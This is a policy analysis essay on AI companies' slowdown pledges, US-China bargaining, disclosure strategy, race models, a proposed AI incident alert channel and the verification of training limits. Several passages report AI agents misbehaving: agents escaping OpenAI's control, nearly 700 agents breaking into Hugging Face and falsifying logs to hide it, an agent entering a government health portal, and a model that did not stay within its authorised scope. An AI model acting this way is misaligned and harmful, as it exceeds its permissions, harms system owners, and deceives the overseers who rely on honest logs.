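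The American government worries about losing the country's lead in AI. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei has tried to answer this worry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, where he describes his third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

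Beijing has reason to be suspicious of the same things in these offers that reassure Washington. In a passage that Alberto quotes, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Chinese officials also have to guess whether a company speaks for its government, and they can learn little about American policy from an offer that the president has rejected.

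### What a government can get accepted at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Each negotiator bargains with a foreign government while also seeking approval from legislators, officials and interest groups at home. Putnam calls the agreements that could win this approval the government's win-set. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

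Suppose that a training limit would shorten the American lead, and that Congress would accept a loss of up to two months. If China insisted on at least three, no agreement would be possible. If the leading American companies then announced that they could accept a loss of four months, and Congress agreed, any limit that shortened the lead by three to four months would satisfy both sides. But the American negotiator could no longer refuse a fourth month by blaming Congress. Putnam notes that a small win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home, makes agreement less likely but strengthens a negotiator's bargaining position. Companies that make generous offers early may therefore lead their government to concede more than it needed to.

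Companies can also narrow a government's win-set, the range of deals it could get approved at home. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, names three bills that Amodei supports as ways to restrain China, including the Chip Security Act. If China would want chips in return for a training limit, Anthropic is making a slower pace easier for Congress to accept but making it harder for the US to offer those chips. Nvidia pushes for looser limits because it wants to sell more chips to China.

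Putnam's main case was the 1978 Bonn summit, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise to the world level. In each country, an influential group already favoured its government's eventual policy but could not get it adopted without foreign pressure. An American company that wanted a slower pace could use a Chinese request for a cap in the same way, unless China's support discredited the idea in Washington.

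A government may also break its word because it cannot deliver, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. A president could sincerely promise Xi a cap and then fail to win the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. Beijing would have less reason to fear this if the companies the cap would restrict had already endorsed it.

### What the offers cost and whether outsiders could check them

| Offer in 2026 | Cost to the company | Could outsiders check it? | Did it depend on others? |
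|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's call for a joint pause (June) | None unless rivals agreed | No, because nobody defined compliance | Entirely |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI (September) | Staff time and some secrecy | Partly, through the evaluators' reports | No, though OpenAI was matching Anthropic |
| OpenAI's training pauses (August and September) | Lost training time | No | No |
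| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Lost sales | Yes, customers can see what is on sale | No |
| White House accord (29 September) | Little | Partly, once companies name their auditors | Six companies signed it |
| Anthropic's training delay (November) | At least six weeks on one run | No | No |

Signing an open letter requires even less sacrifice. Amodei's September essay links its slogan to a July letter, also called "Pacing the Frontier". Anyone can check who signed such a letter, but not whether the signatories then worked more slowly.

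OpenAI gave up more with its pauses. In August it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful attempts (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it halted other training of its most capable models. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, says that the September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that the company cannot see whether its rivals keep comparable standards.

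Both pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's own AI agents had escaped its control. Even an opportunist would stop to repair a system that exposed it to lawsuits, so the pauses are weak evidence that OpenAI would slow down when nothing had gone wrong. The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence for the same reason. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled a planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI could also keep working on the model's successor, as with any delayed release.

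The White House accord, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, involved no slowdown. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Meta could sign it without changing its position. Two weeks earlier its head, Mark Zuckerberg, had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He cited the Muse delay as an example of a company holding back its own model, which requires no agreement with anyone.

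### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay is closer to a training limit than any of the other offers. The company moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, and Amodei says it will wait longer if safety and security have not improved enough by then. He calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company and about a fifth of the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI found for Chinese models.

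The actual loss is probably smaller. Research continues at a smaller scale, and Amodei concedes that it will make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pre-training some models and was about to spend the time post-training them, as it would have done anyway.

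Anthropic says it needed the delay to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. A company determined to win would also want to keep rivals from stealing its next model, but it would be more reluctant to move researchers away from making models stronger. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic has transferred dozens of technical staff, mainly from its training and inference teams, to safety and related work and is transferring more than 100 others. Outsiders cannot count these transfers, but many employees would know if the claim were false.

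Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had put off pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus could bring legal penalties, so the claim is more credible there than it would be in an essay.

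Anthropic is also experimenting with a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's voluntary wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he would accept if his rivals had to wait too.

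### The evaluators by December

Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives the terms. Six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, but they cannot see user data, legal material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, though it can black out information in a few predefined categories.

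METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* says that METR had reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. So the public learned from an outsider that a company calling for a slower pace was speeding up. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The finding also supports Anthropic's argument for regulation, so the company may not have minded its publication.

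OpenAI has done less than Altman promised when he offered evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a specific task for each. Apollo, for instance, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers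 worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The White House accord may have made this shortfall easier to defend, because OpenAI could claim to have kept its word by citing the accord instead of Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the accord and did not mention the pledge.

Another problem is whether the evaluators are independent. Anthropic says that they should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, but they still need its permission to stay. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the independence of the evaluation field and the state of its science.

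Amodei's other two steps have made less progress. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models before release. But those talks began before Amodei's essay, and testing finished models would not limit training.

### Slowing down only while ahead

Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause only months before these offers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it requires as models become more capable. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

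The November delay is consistent with that rule, since Anthropic was doing well. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described it as winning the race. Rivals and foreign governments should therefore expect its restraint to weaken if it falls behind. The rule would also work badly if every company adopted it. Only one company can have a significant lead over all the others, so at most one would pause at a time, and it would resume once a rival came close.

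### "We will if they will"

Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever carried on, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A company can try to avoid this problem with a conditional pledge to slow down if others do too. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* supported a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions, as Fortune (2026) quoted it.

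Suppose three companies, Alder, Beech and Cedar, each promise to slow down if the other two do. Each gains 10 if all three slow down, loses 20 if it slows down while either rival races, and gets 0 if it races. All three would prefer a joint slowdown, but their promises do not start one. Each waits for the other two to slow down first, so all three can keep racing indefinitely without breaking their promises.

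The three companies could solve this by depositing signed pledges with a third party, which would announce a starting date once it held all three. Many treaties take effect in a similar way. But on that date Alder should slow down only if it is more than two-thirds sure that both rivals will. If it treats their decisions as independent, it has to be about 82 per cent sure of each. With six companies instead of three, it would have to be about 92 per cent sure of each of the other five.

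Mistaken accusations could then end the slowdown. Each of the three companies judges the other two every month, for a total of six judgements. If each judgement has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a false accusation, and one accusation is enough to restart the race, the slowdown has a 74 per cent chance of lasting one month and a 16 per cent chance of lasting six.

Conditional pledges are also easy to make insincerely. A company that never intends to slow down can still make the offer if it expects at least one rival to refuse. For this reason, Tech Trenches calls Anthropic's June offer "a pledge that never has to be kept".

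Anthropic's wording leaves unclear how many companies must join to trigger a stop, and whether Zuckerberg's refusal would release the others. The meaning of "stopping" is also unclear, since Anthropic and OpenAI could both say they had paused while doing quite different things. Anthropic's delay affects one pre-training run and lets smaller research continue, while OpenAI's September pause also covered some evaluation and use of its most capable models.

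Compliance is also hard to observe, but the embedded evaluators might help. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could tell each company, without revealing secrets, whether the other was keeping a promise. Its current assignments at OpenAI are narrower and concern alignment and monitoring.

Competition law is another obstacle. American law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrict trade, which could include a joint decision to delay products. Concern for safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A company may slow down on its own, and Congress could require or permit all of them to slow down, but executives who privately agreed on a schedule would be taking a legal risk. Amodei acknowledges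 that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. OpenAI had said in June that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The companies would therefore need help from an administration that has rejected a slowdown.

### Alarm, publicity or favourable rules?

Sceptics see the offers as advertising. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic published its June report three days after confidentially filing to sell shares, released a new model ten days after the September essay and published that essay's sequel eleven days after its shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the sequel, so investors evidently did not treat the delay as a serious loss. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is hard to interpret. Anthropic also launches products and raises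 money so often that almost any announcement would fall near one or the other.

Others suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would burden its competitors. David Sacks accused it in 2025 of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation for its own benefit. A company that had just raised $81 billion could afford mandatory testing and waiting periods more easily than a newcomer could. A draft bill that leaked in October, which Anthropic had promoted in Congress, strengthens this suspicion. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. In his November essay, Amodei instead asks for stronger powers and says that states should be free to go further in most areas.

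Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's treatment of state laws. UA.News also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the debate over AI is public and voters are wary of the industry. A longer waiting period would also most hurt companies that use their own models heavily to build better ones, such as Anthropic.

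There is some evidence of sincere alarm. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, before it sold any shares to the public. Many people who share the alarm still find his proposals inadequate. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that the June call did not seem genuine to him and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

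These motives can coexist, and Anthropic's record is consistent with real concern about AI and a strong wish to stay ahead. A foreign negotiator would learn more from the rules the companies propose. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", so he would presumably oppose a treaty like the one by Scher and colleagues. According to UA.News, he would rather block models that reach certain capabilities without adequate safeguards than limit compute. OpenAI also proposes limits based on capability, and suggests measuring it partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist admits that companies calculate the score differently. Foreign inspectors could count chips much more easily than they could check compliance with either proposal.

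### Chinese companies

In his second step, Amodei invites only companies in democratic countries to coordinate, so it gives Chinese developers no offer to match. The clearest Chinese parallels date from 2024. That May, the Beijing developer Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised safety tests and more openness about what their models can do. Scott Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) compares the December promises with Western ones. Neither the Seoul nor the December promises would slow a company that considered its models safe.

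Chinese executives have complained more about already being slowed down. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money.

Chinese companies cannot easily copy Anthropic's offer, because they are behind and have no lead to give up. If one postponed a training run, rivals might suspect that it lacked the chips. Chinese companies might also hesitate to contradict their government, which wants AI adopted quickly. Domestic bargaining, Putnam's second level, happens in China too, but foreigners see little of it, so they would find it hard to tell whether Chinese companies were widening or narrowing the range of agreements Beijing could accept.

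A Chinese developer's offer would be more convincing if it did not depend on being ahead in AI. For example, the developer could let foreign evaluators test a model before publishing its parameters, and agree to withhold them if the tests revealed a serious danger. Withholding them would be a sacrifice for a company that relies on free distribution to win users, and outsiders could see whether it had published the model.

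## When does disclosing information help a negotiator, and when does it hurt?

A Chinese developer that let foreign evaluators test its model would show them how dangerous and how capable it was. Evidence of danger might help the two governments agree on a limit, but evidence of capability might help a rival catch up or bargain harder. A party to these talks could reveal four main kinds of information, each with different effects.

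| What a party reveals | Who usually gains | Main risk to the party revealing it |
|---|---|---|
| Its capabilities | A strong party that can prove its strength without giving away its methods | Rivals copy its work or race harder |
| Its evidence of danger | Both sides, if the evidence is convincing | It shows its own fear and gets worse terms |
| Its compliance | A restrained party and its rivals | It leaks commercial or military secrets |
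| Its reservation point | The other side | It gets the worst terms it would accept |

In a negotiation, looking weak can be more useful than looking strong. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing claims to be behind and obtains easier terms, and gives China's entry into the World Trade Organization as an example. In a race, however, proof of progress may persuade a competitor to give up. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists this among the known reasons why firms reveal their results in patent races.

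Claims of weakness are also hard to check. A developer can prove it has a strong model by showing it, but cannot prove it has no stronger one. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that American AI specialists find it hard to believe China is focusing on applications, and wonder whether it has a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

### Why silence can give a party away

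In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why a party with bad news may be unable to hide it by keeping quiet. If sellers can prove the quality of their goods for free, buyers will assume that a seller who offers no proof has poor goods. Economists call this the unravelling argument, and it also applies to proof of compliance.

Suppose three states, Arden, Borland and Corvia, have promised to declare all their AI chips. Arden has declared 90 per cent of its chips, Borland 40 per cent and Corvia 20 per cent. An international fund pays each state $1 million for every percentage point it believes the state has declared. The fund knows the three figures but not which state each belongs to, and a trusted inspector will certify any state's figure for free.

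If no state asks for a certificate, the fund assumes the average of 50 per cent and pays each of them $50 million. Arden proves its figure because doing so raises its payment to $90 million. The fund then knows that the other two average 30 per cent and cuts their payments to $30 million each, which gives Borland a reason to prove its 40 per cent. The fund can then work out Corvia's figure without an inspection.

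The argument fails if an inspection leaks valuable secrets. Suppose the leak would cost each state $30 million. Arden still asks for a certificate, because it keeps $60 million after the loss. Borland would keep only $10 million, so it stays silent and collects $30 million, and the fund cannot tell Borland from Corvia. If the leak would cost each state $70 million, even Arden would stay silent, and the fund would learn nothing about any of them.

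An honest state could also refuse an inspection that would clear it of suspicion because it fears exposing weakness. Arden's certificate, for example, might show that it had declared nearly all of a very small stock of chips, and its rivals might then offer it worse terms in other negotiations.

Unravelling also requires outsiders to know that a silent party has something to disclose. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that firms with bad news can hide among firms that have no news. Similarly, outsiders may be unable to distinguish a developer that never tested its models for dangerous abilities from one that ran the tests and disliked the results. If a rule made every developer run the same tests, outsiders would know that a silent developer had results to disclose.

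### Washington, 1921: reading the other side's fallback

No inspector can verify a government's reservation point, the worst terms it would accept, so what a negotiator says about its own is mostly cheap talk. A rival that learns the true figure some other way can gain a great deal. In the earlier bargaining example, a follower that hid its fear of a race could hope to keep 30 per cent of the benefits of a limit, worth 28.5. If the leader knew about the fear and could make one final offer, the follower would get about 24, no better than racing.

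Japan was in this position at the Washington Naval Conference, which opened on 12 November 1921. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a ten-year halt to building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and a 10:10:6 ratio between the American, British and Japanese fleets. The Japanese delegates demanded 7, which their naval planners considered the minimum for defending Japan.

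An American code-breaking office under Herbert Yardley was reading the delegates' telegrams. In his memoir, *The American Black Chamber* (1931), Yardley printed the instructions that Tokyo sent on 28 November. The delegates were to avoid a clash with Britain and the United States, and could fall back to 6.5 if necessary. If they had to go lower, they could accept 6, provided the powers promised not to strengthen their bases in the Pacific.

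Hughes held out for a ratio of 10:6. On 10 December Tokyo authorised its delegates to accept, and the three powers announced their agreement five days later. The treaty, which France and Italy also signed on 6 February 1922, allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000. A ratio of 10:7 would have given Japan 367,500 tons. The difference equalled one and a half ships of the largest size the treaty permitted.

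It is uncertain how much of this difference Hughes owed to the codebreakers. He had proposed 10:6 in public before they read Tokyo's fallback, so he had a reason not to retreat. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, also believed that Japan could not afford a naval race with the United States. The telegrams made it much safer for Hughes to refuse, but without them he might still have got the same ratio, or he might have settled for 6.5 because he feared that Japan would walk out.

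The telegrams had shown Hughes how much Japan wanted a promise about Pacific bases, and Japan got one. Knowing the other side's fallback can thus help a negotiator find a trade as well as press for more. But Yardley's book caused an outcry in Japan when it revealed that the Americans had read the telegrams, and a government that discovers such spying will probably be more suspicious in later talks. Negotiators of AI limits would have to assume that their own instructions might leak, especially now that AI models can find and exploit software flaws.

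### Does knowing a rival's progress make a race safer?

Two related models describe what happens when competitors learn about each other's capabilities. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus s, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

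A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With e at 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that ability matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these probabilities of disaster:

| Maximum ability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know no abilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
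|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When each team knows only its own ability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If each team also knows its rival's ability, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are very able. With full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3. Openness is generally dangerous, but the last row of the table is an exception. When enmity is lower and ability counts for little, teams that know both abilities are safer than teams that know only their own.

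The column in which teams know nobody's ability, not even their own, probably no longer applies. Armstrong and colleagues thought this assumption was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard it would be to build such an AI. Frontier companies now have a much better idea of what they can do.

The danger of openness in this model depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. A tiny lead then decides the race, so close rivals have a strong reason to cut safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for a race between two states. In their model, a lead only raises a state's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on the race's decisiveness, m. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 77 per cent when m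 is 6 and 98 per cent when m is 20.

Learning about a rival has two opposing effects. States compete less when they discover a wide gap, and sacrifice safety to get ahead when they discover a narrow one. If luck plays a large part in the race, a state gains little by cutting safety, and openness makes the race safer on balance. Openness makes the race more dangerous if small leads are decisive and states are very hostile to each other. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch between these two outcomes occurs when m is 6.

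The historical evidence that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer is weaker than their mathematics. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles but kept the real numbers secret. American officials believed they were far behind and built quickly, and by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have avoided this build-up by proving that it was ahead. They also use the launch of the Sputnik satellite, in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, to show how public proof of progress can start a race between close rivals. But a version of the Soviet intercontinental missile carried Sputnik into orbit, so they attribute the American response to much the same technology to secrecy in one example and openness in the other.

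A country that learns it is far behind may also refuse to give up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links falling behind to less safe choices, whereas in the model a wide gap has a calming effect.

Nobody has measured how decisive a lead in frontier AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology refines an existing one, because developers then know how to turn effort into progress. Much of today's AI development fits that description, which is an argument for secrecy. But a follower that can copy a leader's models through distillation may recover from a small deficit, which would make the lead less decisive.

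Neither model includes the option of agreeing on a limit. If the two sides knew each other's capabilities, that could correct the mutual optimism that can rule out a deal. If the same knowledge made an open race more dangerous, they would also have more to gain from avoiding one. Revealing progress is therefore most useful when a deal is within reach and most dangerous when the talks are likely to fail. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the secrecy that makes the race in their model safer can also prevent teams from building enough trust to reach an agreement.

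### Sharing evidence of danger

A government that fears a race can gain by sharing its evidence if the evidence convinces its rival. In the earlier example, a frightened follower that convinced a doubtful leader would cut the leader's minimum share from 70 to 59 per cent. But if the evidence failed to convince the leader, the follower would have revealed its fear without gaining anything.

In Geneva in 2024, American negotiators warned their Chinese counterparts about runaway AI, a danger that had not yet occurred, but failed to convince them. The Los Angeles Times reports, citing four people who attended, that the Chinese delegation dismissed the worries as academic.

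In the spring of 2026, both governments had a more concrete danger to discuss because Anthropic's Mythos model could already break into computer systems. They no longer had to rely on a forecast of the danger.

But evidence that a model is dangerous is often also evidence that it is capable. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official who took part in the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". A Chinese official could conclude that the two countries needed an emergency channel, that China needed a similar model, or both.

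Accidents in the summer changed the talks further. In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide it, according to VOA, citing Reuters. Australia later disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health-data portal. On 20 September Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

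The sequence suggests that the incidents helped turn a general discussion of risk into a specific proposal, but it does not prove this, because the two governments had quietly discussed an emergency channel before the May summit, according to the Los Angeles Times. The incidents also did not lead either government to propose a training limit.

Some evidence of danger might prolong a race. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that keep advancing a dangerous technology until they choose to stop. In its basic version, stopping ends the danger, so firms stop sooner if the technology is riskier at every level. If systems already built remain dangerous, the same increase in risk makes firms race for longer, because they face a high risk even if they stop and so have less of a future to protect. Only the additional risk from the next advance gives them a reason to stop. If this is right, a government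 that wants a limit should concentrate on showing that the next generation of systems would be much more dangerous than the present one.

### The US-China incident channel

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September would make disclosing danger routine. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) compares it with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow established under a 1987 agreement. Staff at the centers work around the clock and exchange short, standard messages about matters that arms control treaties cover.

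Through the nuclear centres, each government reports on its own actions. An AI channel would lack this advantage because private companies carry out most frontier AI work. Al-Sayed notes that some recent hacking incidents came to light only because companies reported themselves. She argues that a similar channel for AI would be pointless without state regulation that holds companies accountable.

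#### Who would report, and when?

Companies would have to tell their own governments about serious AI incidents before the governments could tell each other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report such incidents. The rules would also have to require fast reporting. A 2025 California law generally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even 24 hours may be too long if a foreign government thinks it is under attack.

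EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the US-China alert channel or what would happen after an alert. Triolo expects the channel to need technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The trade officials who led the September talks would be poorly placed to judge whether an AI agent had caused a power failure.

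The threshold for an alert is just as unclear. The White House fact sheet on the September agreement does not define an incident, as Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out. Analysts have suggested quite different standards:

- Triolo would expect an alert if an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
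- Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital.
- Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggests that alerts could cover rogue AI anywhere in the world, as well as acts that might look like an attack.

If an American AI agent copied files from a company in Shanghai without damaging anything, Washington would report it under Triolo's standard but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold like Triolo's would give earlier warning and frequent practice in using the channel, but each alert would reveal something about a company's systems, and officials might start to ignore the alerts. A high threshold like Chan's would protect more secrets, but staff might use the channel for the first time in a crisis.

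The governments could also set different thresholds for different recipients. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Technical staff could handle a minor intrusion themselves.

#### What would each side fear to reveal?

An American alert could expose weak security at a leading company and show foreign spies where to look. It might also have to identify the software flaw that an agent had exploited, which China could use until engineers repaired it. The company would also worry about lawsuits, angry customers and a fall in its share price.

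A Chinese alert might show that a Chinese model was more capable than Washington had thought. That would undermine any claim by Beijing to be behind and could lead to tighter export controls. Beijing might also fear that Washington would use the alerts as evidence against Chinese companies. According to The Straits Times, three US agencies in September accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models, and China called the accusation groundless.

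Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information. The two governments could limit the first message to what the recipient needs to defend itself, such as which systems are affected, and leave out the model's design and the company's records.

#### What would a false or missing alert convey?

Suppose an American AI system has damaged part of China's power grid. Before hearing from Washington, Beijing puts the chance of an accident at 70 per cent and the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 per cent. It also thinks an attacker would falsely report an accident as cover 20 per cent of the time. How a report, or silence, changes Beijing's estimate then depends on how reliably Washington reports real accidents.

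| Share of accidents that Washington reports in time | Chance of an accident after an alert | Chance of an accident after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 37% |
| 30% | 78% | 67% |

If Washington usually reports accidents, an alert is reassuring but silence is alarming. Washington might be silent because a company reported late or did not understand what its own agents had done, and Beijing could mistake the accident for an attack. If Washington seldom reports accidents, silence changes little, but an alert is also less reassuring. As in Dye's analysis, silence is suspicious only if the other side expects the silent party to know something. Unless companies report quickly, a reliable channel could therefore make an unreported accident more dangerous.

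False alerts would also weaken the channel. If Beijing thought an attacker would send a false alert as often as an honest government would report an accident, an alert would leave its estimate at 70 per cent. False alarms sent in good faith would do harm too, because the recipient might shut down important systems needlessly and respond more slowly to the next alert.

The sender of an alert might also say that no human had ordered the attack. That claim would be good evidence of an accident only if the sender normally required human approval for such attacks. Sisson has proposed that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a common definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for different degrees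 of autonomy. Both proposals appear in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, which warns that a government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked.

The sender could make an alert more believable by including something the recipient can check immediately, such as the network addresses the agents were using. Chinese engineers could compare these with their own records and block the agents. An attacker would be more reluctant to hand over the addresses, because this would help stop the attack.

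## What could inspectors actually check?

The recipient of an incident alert can compare it with its own network records, but the evidence of whether a rival is keeping a training limit is inside the rival's data centres. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to show both that a country's declared data centres are not breaking the limit and that it has no undeclared ones.

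A country that wanted to cheat would do so where inspectors were least likely to catch it. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations in declared data centres but only 40 per cent in hidden ones, that country's chance of being caught would be about 40 per cent.

### How large is a forbidden run?

Both tasks depend on how many chips a violation needs. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice. In 100 days it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 29,000 chips, and one of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 290.

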